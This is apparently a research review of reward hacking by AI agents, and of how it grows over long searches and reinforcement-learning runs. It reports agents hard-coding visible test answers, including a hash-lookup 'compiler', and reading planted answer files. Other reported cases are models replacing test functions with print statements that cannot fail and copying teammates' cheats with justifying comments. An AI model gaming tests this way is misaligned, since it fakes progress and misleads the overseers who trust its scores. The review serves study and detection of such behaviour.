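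Timing error also inflates the visible score, since the search keeps the highest measurement. Suppose an agent tries 100 versions, all exactly as fast as the original, and the visible timer has the same 2% error. The best version will appear about 5% faster. When the team then measures training speed, about half of such winners will come out at or below 1.0×, so the rule will label those runs as gaming even though none contains an exploit.

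Timing error of this kind would not produce the reported trend by itself. The best of ten identical kernels also measures above 1.0× almost every time, so the gaming rate would be about half at both step 10 and step 100. The error mainly raises the overall rate, whereas a growing number of small but real improvements to unimportant kernels could make the rate rise over time. The 2% figure is invented, and a careful team could reduce the error by timing each kernel repeatedly, but the labelling rule leaves no margin for it.

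Some of the gaming was probably more serious. The paper gives examples of edits that can act as exploits, such as disabling gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust weights), handling only a narrow set of input shapes, or lowering numerical precision throughout the program. A kernel with one of these edits could look fast by itself but fail or slow down in training. The paper doesn't report how many of the labelled runs contained such edits.

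Other studies have tried to count exploits by having a language model read the code. Shetty and Jain (2025) did this for GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software projects. GPT-5 judged each attempt several times, and the majority vote set the label. They tuned the procedure by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand. They report in their summary that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks, but the text of *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* gives 30% as the average. Both figures are far below 73.8%, but the tasks also differ, so the labelling rule may explain only part of the gap.

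Held-out tests and code review detect different things. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the tests. A model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. Such a judge would be less useful for a kernel that is fast when tested alone but slow when used in training, because the code may contain nothing that looks like a trick.

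### Larger programs and more elaborate tests

*SpecBench* has a clearer held-out score than the kernel study because its visible and held-out suites both measure the share of tests that a program passes. Each visible test checks one feature from the specification, and the held-out tests check combinations of those features. A search step is also larger than in the kernel study, since it is a complete session with a coding agent that can last up to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers.

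Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies for deciding what the agent works on next. Linear search always refines the latest version. Autoresearch refines the version with the highest visible score so far. AIDE keeps a tree of versions and at each step can start a new draft, repair a broken version or improve a promising one. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenCode, an open-source tool, with several other models.

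No strategy was consistently safest. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex achieved its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Visible scores were close to 100% in most of these settings, so a developer could learn almost nothing from them when choosing between programs that differed greatly in quality.

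To study how the gap changed with run length, the team tracked two summaries of it at each search step. The *interquartile mean*, the average over the middle half of runs, measures the typical gap. The 90th percentile is the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller typical gaps, which clearly increased in the later steps. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often grew.

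The typical gap also increased under AIDE and Linear search, but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. Autoresearch is still not a reliable remedy, because the gap never closed and Codex had its worst result under it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer search doesn't reliably remove the gap and makes it worse in several settings. This conclusion is more cautious than the kernel study's claim that hacking compounds with depth, and it fits the mixed results better.

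Some of the increase may come from programs that were improving, since the gap can widen even as the held-out score rises. A program's gap also can't be larger than its visible score, so early drafts that pass few visible tests must have small gaps. A curve of held-out scores by step would show whether continued search was making the programs worse. The released software records both scores at every step, so other researchers could run it to plot this curve.

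The paper also doesn't state how many steps its runs lasted. The software released by Zhao and colleagues has presets for 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and users can set another number. The results therefore probably describe runs of 50 steps or fewer, and they can't confirm what the kernel study found between steps 50 and 100.

Small test suites also add some uncertainty. The SQL database task has 15 visible tests and 11 held-out ones, so one held-out test changes the gap by 9 points. The C compiler task, with 299 held-out tests, gives a much more precise measurement.

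### How the search chose a lookup table

The lookup-table compiler is the clearest example of a search losing real progress. Codex wrote it during an AIDE run that had already produced a genuine compiler. That earlier compiler passed about 24 of the 46 visible tests (53%) and about 129 of the 299 held-out tests (43%).

To build the table, Codex computed a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, from each visible test program's source text and stored it with the program's expected output. When given one of these programs, the new "compiler" looked up its hash and produced instructions that printed the stored output, but the table had no entry for any other program.

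AIDE selected the table of answers over the compiler because the table had the higher visible score, 97% against 53%. While this proxy score rose, the held-out score fell from 43% to zero, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 97. The search worked as designed, since its selection rule did not distinguish a compiler from a list of answers.

A few hidden tests would probably have exposed the table. If the search had compared the two versions on ten tests drawn at random from the held-out suite, the genuine compiler would have passed about four on average and the table none, because the agent never saw those tests and could not have stored their answers. If the tests are treated as independent, the chance of the genuine compiler failing all ten is about 0.4%.

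Other AIDE runs on this task had gaps between 0 and 99 points, with a median of 55. The top of that range came from lookup tables and is higher than this example's 97 points, so at least one other run seems to have found a similar exploit. The gaps of zero came from programs that didn't work, so a developer who chose the program with the smallest gap could end up with one that passed no tests of either kind.

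The paper doesn't report at which step the lookup table appeared, so it is unclear whether a limit of 10 or 20 steps would have prevented it.

### Why task size doesn't measure run length

The step-by-step curves follow the same tasks through a search. *SpecBench* finds that the gap grows by about 27 points per tenfold increase in code (28 in the abstract, with an R² of 0.21), but that trend compares different tasks. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

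Larger tasks also have far fewer tests per line of code. The JSON parser has 45 visible tests for a reference program of 1,500 lines, or one for every 33 lines. The operating-system kernel has 36 for 110,000 lines, or one for roughly every 3,100. Even if agents behaved the same way on both tasks, the kernel's visible tests would miss far more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute the trend to the number of interactions between features, which grows faster than the number of tests for individual features.

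### Longer runs and results from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated Weco's step-by-step measurements. The closest independent evidence comes from agents that build machine-learning models. Their runs can last for days, and the proxy score is usually accuracy on a validation set, which is data the agent uses to compare its models but not to train them.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent developed at Meta for 72 hours on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Eight copies worked in parallel, each with its own GPU. The paper estimates that a conventional single-GPU agent evaluates between 1 and 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks, and that eight GPUs increase throughput about eightfold. A 72-hour run would then cover roughly 24 to 480 candidates, so at least some runs probably went well beyond 100.

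Earlier researchers had reported that such agents peak early and then get worse, and had blamed overfitting. To test that explanation, the Meta team compared two ways of scoring. In one, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. In the other, the software around the agents scored every candidate on the same hidden data, and a separate hidden set determined the final choice. The measure of success was how the final model would have ranked among the human competitors, as a percentile:

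| Scoring method | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, the extra two days helped. The agent came within about four percentile points of the best result it could have achieved by choosing its final model with the true test scores, and this gap shrank slightly between 24 and 72 hours. The loss from selecting on a proxy therefore did not grow with run length, contrary to what Weco's curves might suggest.

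The team concludes that random error in the scores caused the earlier decline. An agent that keeps changing its validation data will sometimes get an easy sample, and the search will then build on a model that scored well only by luck. The best evidence is that results kept improving even when the team picked the final model using the same hidden scores that had guided the search. If the agent had been overfitting to those scores, the chosen models should have become worse.

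There is still some doubt about the cause of the improvement because Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents all at once. The improvement could also come from preventing errors or manipulation in the agents' own scoring. The researchers found cases where a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave it a perfect score and ruined the rest of the search. Without fixed scoring, performance in the table fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, with a standard error of about four, so it is more accurate to say that progress stopped. The team warns that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

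*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result with Claude agents on eight machine-learning datasets. Agents overfitted very little when they received only a validation score for each model and a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. They overfitted more when they could read the validation data itself and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. Under those conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record. The contrast suggests that an agent's access and instructions can matter more than the number of attempts it makes.

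The same paper contains a useful calculation of how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose an agent submits up to T models and learns only whether each one beats its previous best. When it sets its j-th record, the feedback it has received consists of the positions of those j records in the sequence. The first submission is always a record, so there are at most

N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

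possible histories, and each leads to one particular model. If the validation set contains n random examples, the difference between validation accuracy and true accuracy is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

for every such model at once, except with probability δ. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and an overall 5% chance of error spread evenly over seven records, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first record and 4.7 at the seventh.

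Doubling the run to 100 submissions raises the limit at the seventh record from 4.7 points to only 5.1. Reducing the validation set from 5,000 examples to 50 instead raises it to 47. In this setting, the amount of test data matters far more than the length of the run. *SpecBench* tasks have only 15 to 159 visible tests. Its agents also see more than a yes or no after each attempt, which makes it harder to set a limit on how much they could overfit.

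The guarantee from Bertran and colleagues applies only when the validation examples are a random sample of the cases that matter. Weco's kernel tests and *SpecBench* break that condition by design. Weco's tests run a kernel by itself rather than in a complete training run, and the visible tests in *SpecBench* cover single features but not their combinations. Even with thousands more visible tests of the same kind, those gaps could remain after a single step.

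## Whether one exploit makes the next more likely

The gaming rate can rise with run length for three reasons. A longer run gives the agent more chances to game, even if it is no more likely to take each one. Later versions of a program can inherit an exploit that the agent wrote only once. The agent can also become more likely to game at each step as the run continues.

With the same constant 1% chance of an exploit at every step, about 63% of runs produce at least one exploit in 100 steps. Only 1% of the versions written at step 100 contain an exploit if every step starts again from the original program, but 63% do if every step edits the previous version and nothing removes exploits. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from later versions inheriting earlier exploits.

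Later versions are more likely to inherit an exploit if it raises the visible score, because the loop chooses high-scoring versions to work on next. AIDE, the tree search that chose the lookup-table compiler, shows the agent only the ancestors of the version it is editing. An exploit therefore can't influence edits in other branches, but the agent sees it whenever it edits a descendant of the version that introduced it.

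An agent that has used up the easy honest improvements may turn to exploits for the first time. That would make late steps riskier, but it isn't compounding, because it doesn't depend on an earlier exploit. In discussing their kernel results, Zhao and colleagues suggest that later edits often build on an exploit and that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, but they didn't measure the two effects separately.

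### What a constant hazard predicts

If the per-step hazard is a constant h, a run stays free of gaming for n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The share of runs affected by step n is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

In the kernel experiments, the reported figure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. These numbers can be treated only approximately as the share of runs affected so far, because the paper is inconsistent about what they measure, and a run can stop counting as gaming if the agent later finds a kernel that really speeds up training.

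On this reading, the first ten steps imply a hazard of about 3.0% per step and the next 90 imply about 0.6%, so gaming first appeared about five times less often per step after step 10. The share of unaffected runs fell from 73.6% at step 10 to 42.2% at step 100. If the early hazard had continued, only about 5% of runs would have been unaffected by step 100.

The curve therefore neither shows compounding nor rules it out. Compounding concerns what happens after a run's first exploit. Each run adds to the curve only once, when gaming first appears, so a run with fifty exploits adds no more than a run with one.

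The average hazard can also fall without any task becoming safer. Suppose agents can game 58% of tasks, with a constant hazard of 5.9% per step, and can't game the rest. The share affected would be 26% at step 10 and 58% at step 100, as reported. The average hazard falls because runs on gameable tasks drop out once they are gamed, so the remaining runs are increasingly on tasks that agents can't game.

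Differences between tasks can even hide a rising hazard. In this invented example, the hazard rises in both groups of tasks but falls by four fifths overall:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Hazard, steps 1–10 | Hazard, steps 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to game | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard to game | 70% | 0.33% | 0.52% |
| All together | 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The share affected is again about 26% at step 10 and 58% at step 100. A third possibility is that runs move in and out of the gaming category. If 3.4% of the unaffected runs enter it at each step and 2.5% of the affected runs leave it, the result is the same two figures, even though neither rate changes over time. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what happened in each run, and in what order.

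### Hacking again after the first time

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) recorded such sequences in text games. They gave each agent access to a simulated file system and planted a file there containing the answer. Software could then flag every attempt to read the file, without a human or language model having to judge whether a hack had occurred.

In the experiment on repeated hacking, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word in each, and remembered the earlier games. The team ran 20 of these runs for each model. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all read the file containing the answer in some games, while Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never did.

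Models often played several games before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again, and its hack rate after an earlier hack was substantially higher than its overall rate. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which implies that the first hack causes the later ones.

A high hack rate after an earlier hack could also arise because some trajectories are more prone to hacking from the start. Suppose earlier hacks have no effect on later ones, but one trajectory in five has a 90% chance of a hack in every game and the rest have a 2% chance. The overall hack rate is about 20%, but among trajectories with a hack in the first game, the rate in the second game is 83%, because most of them are the hack-prone kind.

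Trajectories of the same model can differ because the model's choices are partly random. An agent that happens to explore the files early may keep doing so. Such differences are hard to measure with 20 trajectories per model. If eight of those trajectories contained 40 hacks in total, the evidence about repetition would still come from only eight independent cases.

The first hack probably does make later ones more likely, because it shows the agent where the answer is. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the answer file was to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. An agent that has just found the file is in much the same position as one told where it is. It may hack again because hacking has become easier, even if it is no more willing to break rules. Moving the file after the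 first hack would help separate these explanations.

The benchmark's usual hack rate also tends to rise with the number of games, because it counts a trajectory if any of its games contains a hack. With a constant 5% chance per game, the rate would be 14% for three games and 40% for ten.

### Choosing which agents see an exploit

An experimenter has to decide which agents encounter an exploit to rule out pre-existing differences between them. Vaid (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as one agent. The November preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

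The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade special-casing the test inputs and asked agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that special-cased the faulty test to pass it broke an explicit rule. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

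In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But this experiment used live teams, so it has the same weakness as the Wordle result. In the first round, before agents had any submissions to read, 33% of them cheated. If cheating is more common on some problems than others, agents on those problems will see more cheats and will also cheat more regardless of what they see.

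Other experiments ruled out differences between problems as an explanation by planting the record and running the same problems under each condition. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 agents cheated in 9% of cases without the planted cheat and 86% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra agents did so in 17% and 58%.

Of the 68 single Luna agents that saw no cheat, 30 (44%) cheated. The rate was this high partly because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and instructions without that sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

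The best evidence that agents' tendency to cheat changes comes from an experiment that gave them two problems in one conversation. Every agent started the second problem with an empty record, so it had no code to copy. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first with an empty record. With 84 conversations in each group, and allowing only for sampling error, the difference could be between about 24 and 52 percentage points.

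When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. So most of the effect seems to depend on keeping the conversation. A loop that starts a new session at each step might lose much of the effect, although an exploit could still persist in the code.

Vaid controlled what agents saw, not what they did, so this doesn't quite show that an agent's own cheating leads to more cheating. Another experiment came closer by presenting an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 (86%) cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's work. That experiment had no group that was shown no cheat, but 86% is well above the 44% who cheated without being shown one elsewhere in the study.

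### When the system rejects the exploit

Many loops discard a bad candidate but leave it in the history that the agent reads. Vaid's results suggest this is risky. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood.

In a further test, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Vaid doesn't report how often agents cheated in this test without seeing a cheat. In the other experiments that rate ranged from zero to 44%, depending on the set-up, so we can't tell how much seeing the rejected cheats contributed to the 34%.

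Even a rejected cheat can show an agent how to pass a test that every correct program fails. An accepted cheat also suggests that the method is allowed. Both the demonstration and the acceptance seem to make copying more likely. When Vaid removed the accepted and rejected labels from the record but left the cheat in place, 74 of 84 agents still copied it.

### Spread through networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Each of the other agents could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

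Copying may not explain all of this rise. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did in a team of the same size with an empty record. Seeing honest attempts fail can apparently make agents more likely to cheat even when there is no earlier cheat to copy. A single agent might respond the same way to a long run of its own failed repairs.

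The cheating also didn't spread to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. By contrast, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat. The missing acceptance labels may partly explain the difference. Earlier exposure therefore doesn't raise the risk of cheating in every setting.

Models also differ in how they respond to exploits they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the opposite pattern between companies. Claude Opus 4.7 often adopted exploits from other agents' code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt. But when GPT-5.5 was given ten examples from one source and its first attempt failed, it produced an exploit during later attempts in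 25% of cases.

### Why exploits die out in some chains

Honest work cannot pass any of Vaid's problems, but in most real loops honest improvements compete with exploits. Hu and colleagues studied that competition in chains of coding agents.

Researchers first trained small models with a weak test program until the models learned to exploit it. They then gave an agent without this training several passing programs from one of these models as examples, and it wrote its own programs for other tasks. The next agent received passing programs from that agent, and so on. Only the first agent saw the trained model's code, so any exploits in later agents' programs were passed on by untrained agents.

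Their theorem gives a condition for growth. Let x be the share of exploits among the passing programs, and let each agent receive k of them at random. If x is small, the chance that one of the examples contains an exploit is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent then produces an exploit of its own, and u its chance of solving a task honestly. For every u honest solutions there are about kxθ new exploits, so the share in the next round is approximately

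R × x, where R = kθ / u

Exploits spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five examples and θ is 10%. If they solve 90% of tasks honestly, R is 0.56, and an initial exploit share of 2% shrinks to 0.3% after three rounds. If they solve only 30% honestly, R is 1.67, and the share grows to about 9%. The agents have the same tendency to copy exploits in both cases, but honest programs crowd out the exploits when tasks are easy.

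The experiments broadly fit this. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions diluted the exploits. But on tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, an exploit that ended the test program early and falsely reported success became much more common. The comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive.

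Code from later in such a chain could spread the exploit much more effectively. When its first attempt failed, Qwen3-235B adopted the exploit in 16% of cases if its five examples came from the original trained model, and in 83% if they came from the sixth Gemini agent in a chain. Better justifications may explain the increase, but the later examples also came from a stronger model, so other improvements in the code could have contributed.

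The formula suggests that in a self-improving loop, the same exploit could be harmless early on and spread later, when honest gains are harder to find. This is only an analogy, because Hu and colleagues assume that agents receive randomly chosen examples and never invent exploits themselves, whereas a loop usually continues from the highest-scoring version.

### Longer chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines task length more directly, testing 13 models on chains of one to seven steps in which each step needs the output of earlier ones. In one chain, the agent finds an unusual period in a log, extracts the relevant records and matches them to other data. Exploits include reading answers from the grader's files and inventing intermediate results to skip work.

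Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to length four, jumped at length five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The average at length five was 8.1%. If the risk were the same at every step, that average would imply about 1.7% per step and a rate of about 11% at length seven. The levelling off doesn't fit a constant risk, and it fits a compounding risk even less well.

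Thaman attributes the jump to the design of the tasks. Agents can check their own work in the first four steps, but the grader first uses hidden data in the fifth. A five-step chain therefore adds a new kind of task as well as another step. To isolate the effect of length, the benchmark would need to put the hidden evaluation at different positions, or compare chains of different lengths that all end with the same step.

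The benchmark is also poorly suited to detecting inheritance because its grader recomputes the intermediate results and rejects forged files, which prevents many exploits from carrying through to later steps. This defence is sensible, but most code-improving loops lack a similar one.

Each model has only five chains at each length, or 65 across all 13 models. Five exploits among 65 chains would be 7.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 17%, so a real rise or fall between lengths five and seven could easily go unnoticed. The reported 8.1% can't be a share of 65 chains, since six exploits would give 9.2%, so the average must involve weighting or additional runs that the paper doesn't describe.

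Harder tasks had a more consistent effect. Thaman made the honest solution take more work while leaving the available exploits unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more on harder games. If the remaining improvements in a run become harder to find, this effect alone could make the hazard rise.

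### Data for a proper test

Testing directly whether one exploit makes another more likely requires labels for every step, not just a score for the finished program. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that such labels are feasible. It assembles 456 human-reviewed agent runs and records where in the run each exploit occurred and what made it possible. The labels also have to separate attempts from exploits that affect the result. In one of these runs, the agent tried to alter a stored build and gave up, then succeeded with a different exploit. The test should count an inherited exploit once, when the agent writes it, and count a new one only if the agent extends it or adds another.

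Researchers also need to run each task several times with different random seeds to tell whether the task tends to produce gaming or a single run happened to go wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, calls for any report on reward hacking to state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after developers close the loophole.

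*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a suitable statistical model, although it studies when agents first choose to end a 20-step episode, not when they game a score. Adapted to this question, with h as the chance of a new exploit at step t, the model could be

log[h / (1 − h)] = step effect + task effect + γ × exposure

The step effect captures any general change in risk as runs get longer, and the task effect accounts for some tasks being easier to game. Exposure is 1 if the run contains an earlier exploit and 0 if it doesn't. A positive γ would be evidence of compounding only if exposure is random. If researchers only observe which runs contain an early exploit, γ will also reflect whatever made those runs prone to gaming.

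To randomise exposure, researchers could pause a run before any exploit has appeared and make many copies. They would insert an exploit into a randomly chosen half of the copies, give the others an honest edit of similar size, and continue all of them for the same number of steps. In a third group, they could delete the exploit from the code but leave it in the agent's history. If new exploits were as common in this group as in the first, the agent would be learning from the history rather than only building on bad code.

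Such an experiment would need far more than 20 runs. If the share of copies with a new exploit increased from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Copies of the same paused run share a history and so are not fully independent, which means researchers would have to repeat the procedure from many starting points and on many tasks.

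## How gaming develops over reinforcement learning runs

In a search with fixed weights, an exploit can influence later steps only if the agent reads it in its history or inherits it in the code it edits. Reinforcement learning adds a third route by changing the weights. Each update makes attempts with above-average reward more likely, so a model that earns reward with an exploit becomes more likely to write a similar one, even in a fresh session on a different problem.

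Suppose a model can't solve a problem honestly but has a 2% chance of writing an exploit in each attempt. With 16 attempts per training step, a step initially has a 28% chance of containing at least one exploit. If every step that contains one doubles the exploit's odds, the chance per attempt rises to 3.9% after one doubling, 7.5% after two and 57% after six. Reaching 57% takes about ten steps on average, and more than half of that time passes before the second doubling. On a graph, the gaming rate would stay low and then rise suddenly, although the loophole was the same throughout. If the weights were fixed and the attempts shared no history, the chance per attempt would stay at 2%.

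This is compounding in the strict sense, and its strength depends on how the model's other attempts perform. All the training experiments described below with a known algorithm use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update strengthens attempts with a positive advantage and weakens those with a negative one. If one of 16 attempts is an exploit, and every success earns 1 and every failure 0, its advantage depends on the other 15:

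| Other 15 attempts | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|
| All fail | 3.87 |
| 8 honest successes, 7 failures | 0.88 |
| All succeed honestly | 0 |

An exploit gains most on problems that the model otherwise fails. When the model also finds honest solutions, the exploit still works, but it gains less because those solutions raise the group average that its reward is compared with.

### Gaming that stops and returns

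In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed how this competition develops in two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models trained for 200 steps on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with 256 attempts per step. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The researchers let the models replace the function that ran the tests, but never told them to.

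Both models went through the same three phases in each of their five runs. During roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts replaced the tests, but most of these exploits failed because the new tests still checked the program's answers and the model's program couldn't pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this exploit dominated the rest of training.

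Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like. A simpler explanation is that training suppressed the failing exploits first, while a rare version that always passed took longer to spread. Wu and Tang didn't test the two explanations against each other.

Two experiments tested whether models return to gaming because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. In the first, which used a mixture of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to gaming. Llama solved fewer of them and did return. The second experiment limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, first to 50 and then to 40, 30, 20 and 10. With tighter limits, both models had a shorter honest phase and returned to gaming sooner. The second experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of easy and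 hard problems, because the tasks and the loophole stayed the same and only the reward for honest work changed.

By the end of training on the harder problems, Phi-4-mini gamed 99.9% of test problems when it could still replace the tests, and Llama gamed 78.9%. When they could not replace the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without the loophole. The difference may partly reflect a habit of not attempting the problem, rather than a loss of skill. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Phi-4-mini still solved 57.3%, compared with 68.2% after training without the loophole.

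### Deciding when gaming has started

In these runs, gaming begins at the first step if every attempt to replace the tests counts, but after step 25 if it counts only once successful exploits dominate.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require two signals at once. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and scores each answer against written criteria. The researchers added a known flaw to the score:

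proxy score = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen shortcut

The shortcut was a set of particular words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself or a fixed three-part layout. The researchers recorded both parts of the score, so they could calculate the proxy gap at every step.

They define the onset as the first step at which the average gap reaches one threshold and the shortcut's share of the top-scoring answers reaches another, after smoothing both over five steps. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and used the most common result. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, trained on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and health questions from HealthBench:

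| Task and shortcut | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing phrase | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

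The model never learned the shortcut in two other settings, blessing phrases on the instruction tasks and the fixed layout on the health questions. For the fixed layout on the instruction tasks, changing only the thresholds moves the onset by 142 steps, longer than the whole period before onset in three of the other runs.

The odds ratio measures whether the shortcut appeared more often in good answers (above 1) or in poor ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. Shortcuts with higher ratios tended to spread earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers that contained them. The pattern is plausible but rests on only six runs.

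The two onset signals are also not fully independent, because both detect the same shortcut. Each answer earns either the full 0.5 bonus or nothing, so an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers contain the shortcut. The second signal uses a text-matching rule to detect it. Neither signal requires the rubric score to fall, so onset marks the spread of the shortcut and not necessarily the start of harm. Some runs did lead to harm. After learning self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below both its original score of 42.8 and the 47.4 it reached when trained without the flaw.

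The timing of a shortcut's onset doesn't reliably predict how fast its use grows afterwards. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the fixed layout, whose share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained model for this layout, it complied only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the layout's share rose, so the difficulty of producing it seems to have been the main obstacle.

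### Predicting the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset more simply, as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits. If a run never reaches half, the paper records its last step as the onset. A run that levels off at 40% would therefore get the same onset as a run with no gaming.

Their dataset contains 325 runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode problems. In most runs, the loophole again let the model supply its own test function. The exploit label also covers failed attempts to weaken the tests and correct programs submitted with weakened tests, so the share of wrong programs that earn full reward may be well below half at onset.

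Deng and colleagues found that a model that games more often before training can take substantially longer to reach the onset, while a model that rarely games at first can discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. GRPO gives an exploit a smaller advantage on a problem the model often solves honestly than on one it always fails, which may explain this result.

Training settings also affect when gaming starts. It tended to start earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. In the opening example, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 64 would raise the chance of finding the exploit in the first step from 28% to 73%. Gaming also started earlier when the model saw easy problems first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already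 found.

To predict the onset, they simulate the feedback without training the model. For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other result. It draws imaginary attempts, calculates which ones did better than the rest of their group, and updates the probabilities. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb

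The offset is the change in a behaviour's log-odds, measured against any other result, since training began, and η is the learning rate. A and b depend on the attempts drawn at that step. A amplifies or shrinks earlier changes, and b adds a new one, which can come from attempts at other problems. Each doubling of the odds in the opening example adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the offset.

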